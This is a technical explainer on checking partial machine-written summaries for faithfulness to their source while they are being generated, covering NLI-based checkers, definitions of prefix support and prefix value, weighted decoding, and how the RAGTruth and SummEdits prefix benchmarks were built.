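# Prefix-level factual consistency checking: testing a partial summary against its source as it is written

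## Background: how a summary is generated and how a finished one is checked

Prefix-level factual consistency checking is a technique for catching errors in a machine-written summary while a language model, called the generator, is still writing it. The generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text from the first token up to any given point is a prefix. At each point, the technique tests whether the prefix can still belong to a summary that the original document, called the source, supports. It uses a checker, a separate model or statistic that scores how well the source supports a piece of text. Researchers built most existing checkers to judge finished text.

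The following example is invented, probabilities included, and will serve throughout. The source is a short news item:

> Two trains collided near Halden on Monday. Four passengers were injured and none was killed. The operator said a signal had failed.

The generator has so far written "Four passengers were". For the next word, it gives "injured" a probability of 0.5, "killed" 0.3 and "left" 0.2. (Real generators spread their probability over tens of thousands of tokens. In this example, only three words are possible, and each is one token.) If the generator draws the next word at random from these probabilities, there is a 30% chance that the summary will report deaths that the source expressly rules out.

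### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if the source entails everything in it, meaning that someone who read the source would conclude that the summary is true. A faithful summary can still contain false statements. Suppose the reporter at Halden counted four injured passengers when there were five. "Four passengers were injured" is then false, but a summary containing it can still be faithful, because the error is in the source.

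The opposite case, true but unsupported, is common. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article on asylum seekers that mentions only a "Mr Juncker". The machine-written summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name were correct, but neither is in the article. The generator added them from what it had learned in training.

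Researchers usually call any part of a summary that the source doesn't support a hallucination, even if it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divided hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. "Four passengers were killed" would be an example, since the passengers, the number and the word "killed" all appear in the Halden report. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that isn't in the source, such as fog on the line.

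Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, meaning additions the source doesn't support, were wrong. Cao and colleagues found that a much larger share were true in summaries from BART, a stronger summarizer. Of 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in those summaries, 441 were unsupported but true, and 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one covers whole phrases and the other only particular items, but they suggest that as generators learn more about the world, a larger share of what they add will be correct.

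Both groups therefore argued that a summary may contain true background knowledge. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues were stricter in *SUMMAC* (2022), counting any unsupported addition as an inconsistency, even if it was accurate. Prefix-level checking does the same, because its checker has only the source as evidence and cannot distinguish a correct "Jean-Claude" from an incorrect one.

### How the generator picks its words

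A generator receives the source as part of its input, along with whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

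$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Logits of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 would give the three probabilities in the Halden example, to within rounding.

The generator then chooses one token, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. This procedure is called decoding. The simplest form, greedy decoding, always chooses the most probable token, here "injured". It gives the same output every time for the same input, and Jurafsky and Martin note that its text tends to be generic and repetitive.

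The usual alternative is to choose each token at random, weighted by its probability. Sampling from the full distribution regularly produces improbable tokens, because there are so many of them that their combined probability is significant, and the text becomes less coherent as a result. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling, now better known as top-p sampling, to address this. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number *p*, discards the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

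With *p* at 0.75, "injured" alone (0.5) falls short, and "injured" with "killed" (0.8) is enough, so "left" drops out:

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Probability after top-p, *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| injured | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| killed | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| left | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Top-p sampling has made the false word "killed" more likely. It removes improbable words, and "killed" is not improbable after "Four passengers were" in a story about a train collision.

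Beam search, long the standard method for summarization, puts off the decision. It carries several prefixes forward at once, scores each by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, and after every step keeps only the best few. (In practice programs add logarithms, which gives the same ranking.) With two beams, the first step in the example keeps "injured" at 0.5 and "killed" at 0.3. Now suppose that after "injured" the generator is undecided, with "and" at 0.4, "when" at 0.35 and "near" at 0.25, while after "killed" it gives "when" 0.9 and "near" 0.1. The candidates then score as follows:

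- "injured and": 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- "injured when": 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175
- "injured near": 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125
- "killed when": 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- "killed near": 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

The two remaining candidates are "killed when" and "injured and". The false one now ranks first because the generator gave its continuation a higher probability, which has nothing to do with the source.

All of these methods rely on probability, which is only loosely tied to faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues point out that most summarizers are trained to reproduce human-written summaries word by word, which does not necessarily reward staying with the source. Sometimes it rewards departing from it. The human "summaries" in XSum, the BBC dataset they studied, are the introductory sentences that journalists wrote for their articles, and often contain facts that the article body lacks. A generator trained on them learns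 to add facts too.

### Checking a finished summary

The standard tool for checking a summary is natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" case). To check a summary, we use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, then compare the entailment probability with a threshold, often 0.5. Given the Halden report, a good model should classify "Four passengers were injured" as entailed, "Four passengers were killed" as contradicted, and "The injured passengers went to hospital" as neutral. The last two both count as unfaithful.

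Early attempts at this went badly. Laban and colleagues cite one study in which an off-the-shelf NLI model separated consistent from inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. They attribute the low accuracy to text length, since NLI training data consist mostly of single sentences, whereas a source document may have fifty or more. In their example, a model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary assigned an entailment probability of 0.91, although the document did not support the third sentence.

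Their solution, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. For each summary sentence it keeps the highest entailment score that any source sentence gives it, and then it averages these maxima. In the illustration the three maxima were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the bad third sentence stood out clearly, and the average was 0.67. A trained variant replaces the maximum with a small learned function of all the scores for a summary sentence. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on a collection of six datasets, 5% above earlier work. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the consistent texts that a checker accepts and the inconsistent ones that it rejects.)

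This design has two weaknesses. Averaging dilutes an error, so the summary that scored 0.67 would pass a threshold of 0.5. Comparing sentences pair by pair also misses support spread over several source sentences. "A collision that the operator blamed on a signal injured four passengers" is a fair summary of the Halden report, but no single sentence in the report entails it.

*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses both. It describes small dedicated checkers that compare each summary sentence with the document and give it a verdict, using a threshold of 0.5. The novelty is mainly in the training data. In one of two methods, the language model GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts, and the stronger GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that implied it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim, and further documents with one sentence missing,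 which usually do not. A checker trained on such near-identical documents has to learn to check every fact and combine evidence across sentences. The largest model has 770 million parameters and was trained on about 35,000 examples, including 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset.

On a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets, this model scored 74.7% balanced accuracy, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 67.9% for the simpler version of SummaC. Running it over the whole test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. These results are from 2024 and much stronger language models now exist, but the price gap matters most for prefix checking because a checker may have to run at every token.

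Specialized training data of this sort may not be necessary. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, showed that a plain NLI model can outperform more elaborate methods without any sentence-pair machinery. They adapted its training data to dialogue, used the contradiction probability as well as the entailment probability, and randomly switched off parts of the network while running the model to make its predictions more robust.

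### Precision, recall and F1

Balanced accuracy is one way to grade a checker. Plain accuracy is a poor one, because errors are usually rare. Take 1,000 summary sentences of which 50 are unsupported. A checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time and finds no errors at all. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, sets out the usual alternatives. With unsupported text as the thing to find, they are:

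$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{all alarms}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{all unsupported items}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a checker raises 60 alarms on those 1,000 sentences and 30 are correct, its precision is 30/60, or 0.5, its recall is 30/50, or 0.6, and its F1 is about 0.55. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a checker can't score well on it by maximizing one if the other is low. A checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.1. Raising the threshold for entailment probability above which a sentence is approved produces more alarms, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

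### Whole sentences and partial ones

SummaC and MiniCheck both need a complete sentence, and MiniCheck scores the sentence as a whole, without showing which words are at fault. This is often good enough for grading finished summaries, but Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixNLI* that steering a generator requires a checker for partial text, which they propose. A summary is generated one token at a time, with each token chosen from the prefix so far, while NLI models were trained on hypotheses that were complete sentences.

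In the Halden example, the generator makes the important choice after three words, "Four passengers were". "Four passengers were killed" reads as a complete sentence, so an ordinary checker might well reject it. "Four passengers were left" is unfinished and asserts nothing definite yet. It could become a true sentence or a false one, and a model trained only on whole sentences has not been trained to score it. The checker could wait until the full stop, when its input would again resemble its training data, but by then a generator that chose "killed" has already written the rest of the sentence to fit.

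## Deciding what it means for a partial summary to be supported

An unfinished text such as "Four passengers were" is neither true nor false, so Harary and colleagues define a prefix as entailed by a source if some sensible completion could produce a full text that the source entails. They count the whole prefix as not entailed once it contains a detail the source doesn't entail.

The word "supported" keeps this question apart from ordinary entailment. Let $x$ be the source, $y$ the prefix, $z$ a completion, $yz$ the two joined together, and $C(y)$ the set of sensible completions of $y$. Then:

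$$y \text{ is supported} \iff \text{there is some } z \in C(y) \text{ such that } x \text{ entails } yz$$

"Four passengers were" passes because "injured" can follow, and "Four passengers were left" passes because "injured in the collision" can follow. "Four passengers were killed" fails, at least with any ordinary continuation, because the source rules out deaths.

The same idea is common in code generation. Grammar-constrained decoding blocks any token that would make a program or data file invalid, and *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls a token viable if some completion after it satisfies the constraint. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) builds trackers for partial programs. These trackers have a "prefix property", which means that every state they can reach can lead to a valid finished program. In both cases, formal rules determine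 which texts are valid, but no comparable rules exist for faithful English summaries, so Harary and colleagues need the word "sensible".

### What follows from the definition

The empty prefix is supported as long as the source has at least one faithful summary, and a sentence copied from the source is usually one. Stock openings such as "The" or "On Monday" are therefore supported too, even in summaries that later become unfaithful.

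Once a partial summary loses support, adding more text cannot restore it. Suppose "Four passengers were left" is supported because "injured in the collision" completes it faithfully. Then the shorter prefix "Four passengers were" is also supported, because "left injured in the collision" completes it to the same text. In general, if $z$ completes the longer prefix $yw$, then $wz$ completes $y$, so every prefix of a supported prefix is supported. An unfaithful summary begins supported and ends unsupported, so it loses support at exactly one token.

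That token isn't always where an annotator would start marking the error. Annotators mark spans, and the onset of an error is the first token of the first unsupported span. In one of Harary and colleagues' training examples, a summary reports that Francis "has been sworn in as the new Pope of Argentina", and GPT-4 marked "Pope of Argentina" as unsupported, which puts the onset at "Pope". But a summary that has reached "the new Pope of" could still continue with "the Catholic Church", so under the definition it is supported until "Argentina".

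If the source entails a text as it stands, the text is also supported as a prefix, since the generator could stop there. But while the text can still grow, it can be supported as a prefix without being entailed as it stands. The two tests are certain to agree only when the summary is closed, meaning that the generator has produced the special token that ends its output. A full stop doesn't close a summary, because a later sentence can still qualify an earlier one. Koev's *Parentheticality, Assertion Strength, and Polarity*, a linguistic study of how speakers qualify their claims, discusses a pair of sentences in which the first states without qualification that some burglars fled and the second adds that at least this is what John said.

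Adding words to a partial summary can restore entailment but not support. The Halden report ends with "The operator said a signal had failed." Suppose the summary so far is "A signal had failed". Read as a finished text, it presents the operator's claim as fact, and the source doesn't entail it. Add ", the operator said" and the source does. An ordinary entailment checker run at every token would flag an error and then retract it. Under the completion test, the prefix is supported throughout, because ", the operator said" is a normal way to finish the sentence.

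*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that allows recovery. It treats hallucination as a state of the whole chain of reasoning so far, which can worsen after a bad step and improve when later steps correct it. Claude 4.5 labeled both the individual steps and the state after each one. In chains from a Llama model, 39% of steps were hallucinated, but the chain was in a hallucinated state after 59% of all steps, because errors often outlast the step that introduces them. Allowing recovery makes sense for reasoning because the final answer is what matters, and a corrected mistake doesn't harm it. A summary has no final answer, and one that says "Four passengers were killed. In fact, none was" still contains a false sentence, so a definition without recovery suits summaries better.

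### Sentences that test the definition

The definition's two clauses conflict when attribution comes late. "A signal had failed" is supported under the first clause, because a sensible completion exists, but not under the second, because it already contains a detail that the source gives only as the operator's claim. Harary and colleagues present the second clause as a consequence of the first, but that is true only if no sensible completion can take a detail back, and ", the operator said" does. The conflict concerns a kind of error that they count, since their instructions to GPT-4.1 for grading finished summaries list stating an opinion as fact among the errors. A summary that ends after "A signal had failed" is therefore wrong, but the two clauses give different answers about whether it was already wrong before it ended.

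Work in linguistics gives some support to the second clause. Koev argues that "The dean greeted the secretary, Jill said" makes two assertions, one about the dean and one about what Jill said, and that the tag "Jill said" weakens the first without removing it. *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and discourse* likewise describes the main clause as both independently asserted and part of what the tag reports. How much the tag weakens the claim depends on its verb. Koev asked ten American English speakers whether a sentence ending in "Jill claimed" or one ending in "Jill discovered" made it more likely that Jack was a bad father, and nine chose "discovered".

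On this account, ", the operator said" is only a partial repair, and ", the operator discovered" would hardly be one. Most newspaper readers would still accept "A signal had failed, the operator said" as a fair summary of the Halden report, so the first clause seems the better guide, though a strict annotator could reasonably prefer the second.

Negation usually causes little trouble for prefix checking in English, because "no" and "not" usually come before the words they cancel. A tag at the end of an English sentence also generally can't reverse the claim before it. Koev notes that "I think" can follow "Snowden is a Russian spy" as a tag but "I doubt" cannot, and by the same rule "Four passengers were killed, the operator denied" is unacceptable. Still, "Passengers were killed" can continue "in neither train", and the full sentence is stiff but faithful to the report.

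In German, negation often comes late in the sentence. "Laut Betreiber funktionierte das Signal nicht" means, word for word, "According to the operator worked the signal not". Without the last word, it means that the signal worked according to the operator, which is the opposite of what the operator said. The first clause accepts this prefix, but the second would flag it even though the full sentence is faithful. Harary and colleagues trained their checker only on English, so their results don't show how it would handle such sentences.

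Garden-path sentences lead the reader to an early interpretation that later words force them to revise. "Four passengers injured" looks like the start of a claim that the passengers injured somebody, until it continues "in the collision survived". The definition handles such sentences correctly, because a partial summary needs only one faithful completion to be supported, but a checker may settle on the wrong reading too early. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used 72 garden-path sentences to compare the probabilities that language models gave to next tokens fitting each reading, and confirmed that the models show garden-path effects. A checker built on a language model could well show the same effects.

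A prefix can also stop in the middle of a word. If fourteen passengers had been injured at Halden, a summary that began "Four" would look wrong, but it would be supported because "teen" could follow. The definition applies to such fragments unchanged, but they pose a practical problem. A model reads text in its own tokens, and a cut in the middle of a word can force a token boundary that rarely occurs in its training data. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls this the prompt boundary problem. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that it significantly degrades the text that models write next, and that it arises often in languages where spaces don't reliably separate units of meaning. Both papers study models that continue a text, but a checker might have the same problem if it receives "Four" from a generator with a different vocabulary.

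### How much rests on "sensible"

A strange enough ending can cancel almost any claim. "Four passengers were killed" can continue "is not what happened", and the Halden report entails the resulting sentence. An invented detail such as "There was fog on the line" can likewise continue "is a claim that the report does not make". If every grammatical ending counted, every prefix would be supported and the definition would exclude nothing. The definition therefore depends on the word "sensible", which Harary and colleagues don't define.

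On one reading, a completion is sensible if a competent summarizer might write the resulting text. This allows ", the operator said" and excludes "is not what happened". It requires judgement, and two annotators might disagree about "in neither train". The argument that support cannot return once it is lost still holds, because the annotator judges the whole text, which is the same whether the completion starts from the shorter prefix or the longer one.

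A reading that is easier to measure would count a completion as sensible if the generator gives it at least a certain probability, say 0.05. The argument then fails, because a prefix can lose its support and regain it. Suppose that after "A signal had failed" the generator writes a comma with probability 0.02, and that after the comma it writes "the operator said" and stops with probability 0.5. From "A signal had failed", the full repair has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is below the threshold. If there is no other repair, the prefix is unsupported. Once the comma is written, the rest of the repair has a probability of 0.5, so the prefix is supported again. A summary could therefore lose its support several times, with no single point at which it went wrong.

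A loose reading of "sensible" lets errors continue, while a very strict one blocks faithful sentences, such as those that attribute a claim only after stating it. Loose checks have the same weakness in code generation. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* points out that a tracker that accepts every syntactically correct program never blocks a good program but lets through programs with type errors.

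Borderline prefixes may be uncommon in practice. Harary and colleagues examined 60 of their checker's mistakes, 30 prefixes it had wrongly approved and 30 it had wrongly rejected. They attributed only one of the wrong approvals and four of the wrong rejections to a prefix that was ambiguous or too short. However, their test data leave out every prefix that stops partway through a marked error, where borderline cases are most likely, so these figures probably understate the problem.

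### Two other things a checker could estimate

A supported prefix has at least one good ending, which the generator may be very unlikely to write. An alternative is to ask how likely this particular generator is to finish well. The answer is the prefix value:

$$V(y) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x, y) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ entails } yz]$$

Here $P(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the generator, given the source and the prefix, completes the summary with $z$. The last factor is 1 if the source entails the finished text and 0 if not. $V(y)$ is therefore the probability that the generator, continuing from this prefix, produces a faithful summary.

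The idea comes from work on controlling the style and content of generated text. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to read a prefix and predict whether the finished text would have some desired property, such as formality. In one test, a generator had to complete a couplet by placing a word that rhymed with "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. A test that checked only whether the words so far broke a rule would not have favored "pretty".

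Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, known as NADO, defined the value as above for any yes-or-no test of a finished text. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, applied it to faithfulness, on the grounds that faithfulness is well defined only for a whole text. (Their training labels, however, change from 1 to 0 at the first unsupported token, which is closer to a test of support.)

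To put numbers on the Halden example, suppose that after "Four passengers were injured" the generator finishes faithfully 90% of the time, and after "killed" it never does. After "left" it writes "stranded" with probability 0.4, "dead" with 0.35 and "injured" with 0.25. Only "left injured" is faithful, and we can assume that a summary which takes that route stays faithful to the end. The three values are then 0.9, 0 and 0.25. The value of "Four passengers were" is their average, weighted by the generator's probabilities:

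$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$$

Meng and colleagues point out that this averaging rule holds at every step. The value of a prefix can therefore rise as well as fall. Here it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the next word is "injured" and falls to 0.25 if it is "left".

The definition of the prefix value doesn't need the word "sensible", because bizarre endings count only in proportion to their tiny probabilities. (Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the value of "killed" is really a very small number that rounds to 0.) The disadvantage is that the value depends on the generator. If a more careless generator continued the same prefix, the value would be lower.

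The same problem arises in grading mathematical reasoning step by step. Researchers often score a step by having a model complete the solution from that step several times and counting the correct answers. *SCAN* (2025) argues that this measures the completing model's chance of success, which can differ greatly from the correctness of the step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also distinguishes models that judge the current step from "value models", which predict future success.

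Sampled completions can also be used to test whether a prefix is supported. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes scoring a step either by the share of completions that succeed or by whether at least one does. For summaries, the share estimates the prefix value, and a single faithful completion proves support if it is a sensible one. Unfaithful completions are much weaker evidence that a prefix is unsupported. If "Four passengers were left" has a value of 0.25, four random completions will all be unfaithful with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so the prefix would look unsupported in almost a third of such trials.

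Another possible target is the score of a single completion. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had the generator provisionally finish each partial summary, usually by greedy decoding, and gave the prefix the score of the completed text. They did this because existing faithfulness metrics worked poorly on partial summaries.

If the scorer is perfect and the completion sensible, this method never approves an unsupported prefix, since the faithful completion is itself proof of support. It can reject a supported one, though. After "left", greedy decoding chooses "stranded", so the prefix gets a bad score even though "injured" was available. Harary and colleagues raise the same objection, that the only error may lie in the provisional ending. If the most probable ending after "injured" is faithful, the three targets compare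 as follows:

| Next word | Generator's probability | Supported? | Prefix value | Greedy completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| injured | 0.5 | yes | 0.9 | faithful |
| killed | 0.3 | no | 0 | unfaithful |
| left | 0.2 | yes | 0.25 | unfaithful |

### Sampling only faithful summaries

We could make the generator write as it normally does, but never unfaithfully, by sampling many complete summaries and discarding the unfaithful ones. The prefix value gives next-word probabilities that achieve the same result without generating summaries that have to be discarded.

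Let $F$ be the event that the finished summary is faithful. The probability we need for the next word $w$ is $P(w \mid x, y, F)$, its probability given that the summary will turn out faithful. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid x, y, F) = \frac{P(w \mid x, y)\, P(F \mid x, yw)}{P(F \mid x, y)} = P(w \mid x, y)\,\frac{V(yw)}{V(y)}$$

The second step only substitutes the definition of $V$, the probability of finishing faithfully from a given prefix. Because $V(y)$ is the same for every candidate word, we can multiply each word's probability by $V$ of the prefix it would create, then rescale the results to sum to one.

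When these fractions are multiplied over a whole summary, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the summary's original probability times $V(\text{finished summary})/V(\text{empty prefix})$. The numerator is 1 for a faithful summary and 0 for an unfaithful one, and the denominator is the same for all. Faithful summaries therefore keep their probabilities relative to one another, and unfaithful ones have zero probability. Meng and colleagues derive the same rule by finding the distribution closest to the original generator's among those that never produce a failing text.

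A simpler method is to exclude unsupported prefixes and rescale what is left. In the Halden example, that means removing "killed" and dividing the other two probabilities by 0.7:

| Next word | Original probability | Probability × value | Weighted by value | Unsupported words excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| injured | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| killed | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

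With a perfect checker at every step, both methods would produce only faithful summaries. But exclusion produces "left" almost three times as often as it should, and must then block 75% of the generator's probability to reach "injured".

How the first choice is made matters more when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the next step settles whether the summary is faithful, and the checker lets through a fifth of the unfaithful probability at that step. After "left", this leaves a probability of 0.15 for unfaithful summaries and 0.25 for faithful ones, so 37.5% of those summaries are unfaithful. After "injured", it leaves 0.02 and 0.9, so about 2% are unfaithful. Overall, about 12% of summaries will be unfaithful if the first choice is made by exclusion, and about 6% if it is weighted by value.

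Research on grammar-constrained decoding has measured the same discrepancy. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proved that excluding invalid tokens gives the correct probabilities only if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid text. It measured the gap as total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap, and 0.19 for the last two columns of the table above. With the language model Qwen3-8B, the gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small sets of valid data records. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case because the model writes a valid string unaided only about once in ten million attempts. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) also distinguishes exclusion from true conditioning, and *GrammarRL* (2026) adds that computing the ideal probabilities exactly is generally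 impractical.

It is impractical for summaries too, because the sum in $V$ runs over every possible ending. Meng and colleagues therefore train a separate model to estimate it. If the estimate is always within a factor $\delta$ of the true value, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, 0 when they are identical) between the ideal distribution and the one obtained stays below $(2L + 2)\ln\delta$, where $L$ is the length of the text. For a 60-token summary and a factor of 1.1, that limit is about 11.6. If the estimates also satisfy the averaging rule, the limit falls to $2\ln\delta$, or about 0.19, whatever the length, so Meng and colleagues penalize estimates that violate the rule during training.

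### Which target suits which task

Support is a better target than prefix value for detecting errors. An alarm is a judgement about words already written, so whether it is correct shouldn't depend on which model writes the next ones. Each unfaithful summary also has a single point where it stops being supported, and researchers can measure a checker's delay from that point. An alarm that went off whenever the prefix value fell below 0.5 would flag "Four passengers were left", which contains no error yet. If the generator produced faithful summaries only 40% of the time, the alarm would go off before the first word.

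A result from content moderation complicates this. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the likely continuations of a response would be. They compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the first point at which a response is already unsafe. Of 813 unsafe responses, the largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% entirely, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their false alarm rates on harmless responses were about the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%. The two systems also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the gain may not all come from forecasting.

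Forecasting evidently can work for detection when the aim is to stop a response before it becomes dangerous. With a partial summary such as "Four passengers were left", the aim is instead to choose a good next word.

The prefix value is the better target for steering, because the choice of a word should consider what the generator is likely to write after it. Harary and colleagues nevertheless steer with a checker trained to test support. This has a practical advantage, because the same checker can work with any generator. The prefix value depends on the generator, so a model that estimates it would need to be retrained, or at least retested, for each new generator.

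The checker's output is also a probability, so it is easy to mistake for a prefix value. A score of 0.6 for "Four passengers were left" would mean an estimated 60% probability that a faithful completion exists, while the prefix value of 0.25 means that a quarter of the generator's completions are faithful. A perfect test of support would give both "injured" and "left" a score of 1, so it would leave the generator's relative probabilities for them at 0.71 and 0.29.

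## Labelling partial summaries

Training and testing a prefix checker requires many partial summaries labelled as supported or unsupported. To apply the definition directly, someone would have to decide whether each prefix has any sensible completion that is faithful. Harary and colleagues avoid this by deriving the labels from finished summaries whose errors have a known location.

In a faithful summary, every prefix is supported. For an unfaithful one, the procedure is:

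1. Find the first unsupported span.
2. Label every prefix that ends before the span as supported.
3. Label every prefix that ends at the span's last token, or later, as unsupported.
4. Discard every prefix that ends inside the span.

Suppose a summary of the Halden report reads "Two trains collided near Halden and killed four passengers." and an annotator marks "killed four passengers". Counting the full stop as a token, the summary has ten prefixes. The first six are supported and the last two are unsupported. The prefix ending at "killed" should be labelled supported, because the sentence could still continue with "nobody", but the one ending at "four" should be labelled unsupported, because it has no sensible faithful ending. Harary and colleagues drop both prefixes because the annotation puts both words in one span and so doesn't show where support ended.

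The labels still depend on how each summary ends. The prefix "A signal had failed" counts as supported if the summary continues with ", the operator said", but a strict annotator would mark the same four words as unsupported if the summary stopped there.

### The two test sets

The larger test set, RAGTruthPrefixes, contains errors that language models made without being told to and that people marked by hand. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses for *RAGTruth*, which six models wrote from supplied documents. These include 5,658 summaries of 943 news articles, and about 30% of the summaries contain a marked error. Two annotators marked each response independently, with a third review if they differed considerably. They marked anything that was not in the source, even if it was probably true, which is the strict standard prefix checking needs.

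Mistral-7B and the smallest Llama 2 model wrote 62% of the unfaithful summaries in RAGTruth, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together wrote less than 8%. The set therefore mostly tests whether a checker can catch the mistakes of small models from 2023. Recent papers still use it, including *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) and *LUMINA* (2025), which also uses an extension with responses from the newer Llama 3 8B.

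Harary and colleagues split the RAGTruth summaries into sentences and build prefixes from each sentence separately. This departs from their definition, under which a summary that loses support can't regain it. Suppose a summary says "Four passengers were killed. Two trains collided near Halden." and the source supports only the second sentence. Under the definition, every prefix after "killed" is unsupported, but in this test set the second sentence's prefixes don't include the first sentence, so they are all supported. Only 7.8% of the prefixes are unsupported, so plain accuracy would be a poor measure.

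The smaller set, SummEditsPrefixes, comes from SummEdits, a benchmark from *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023). An annotator read a document and confirmed that its summary was faithful and well written. GPT-3.5 then produced many slightly edited versions, and the same annotator labelled each one consistent, inconsistent or borderline. Judging an edit is quick for someone who already knows the document, so the 6,348 edited summaries in ten subject areas cost only about $3,000.

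The benchmark leaves out borderline cases, about 6% of the edits. Excluding them raised the annotators' average agreement from 0.82 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but it also removed some of the cases where support is hardest to judge.

SummEdits does not mark unfaithful spans, so Harary and colleagues compare each unfaithful summary with its original version. They remove the longest shared prefix and suffix and treat what remains of the edited version as the span. They use only news summaries with at most one edit. With two edits, this method would also mark everything between them.

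Even with one edit, the method can place an error too early. If "Two trains collided near Halden" is edited to "Four trains collided near Halden", the method labels the prefix "Four" as unsupported, although the summary could still continue "Four passengers were injured", which the source may support.

In an unfaithful summary, the unsupported prefixes are always longer than the supported ones, so a checker could do well just by flagging long prefixes. To prevent this, Harary and colleagues select equal numbers of supported and unsupported prefixes at each length.

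| | RAGTruthPrefixes | SummEditsPrefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of errors | six models, unprompted | edits by GPT-3.5 |
| How spans were found | human marking | comparison with original |
| Supported prefixes | 194,283 | 4,455 |
| Unsupported prefixes | 16,395 | 4,455 |
| Source documents | 880 | 25 |
| Average span, in tokens | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Average prefix, in tokens | 14.7 | 27.6 |

In RAGTruthPrefixes, discarding means that the first unsupported prefix for an error of typical length comes almost 11 tokens after the error begins. A checker could therefore score well on this set and still react slowly while the generator is writing the error.

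SummEditsPrefixes also has very few source documents. Each contributes 356 prefixes on average, many of which differ by a single token, so a checker that misreads one article may get hundreds of related answers wrong. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent examples such a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prefixes, $m$ is the number per document, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a checker's results on two prefixes from the same document. No one has published $\rho$ for this set, but even a low value of 0.05 would make the 8,910 prefixes equivalent to about 475 independent ones. Small differences between checkers on SummEditsPrefixes are therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

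### The training data

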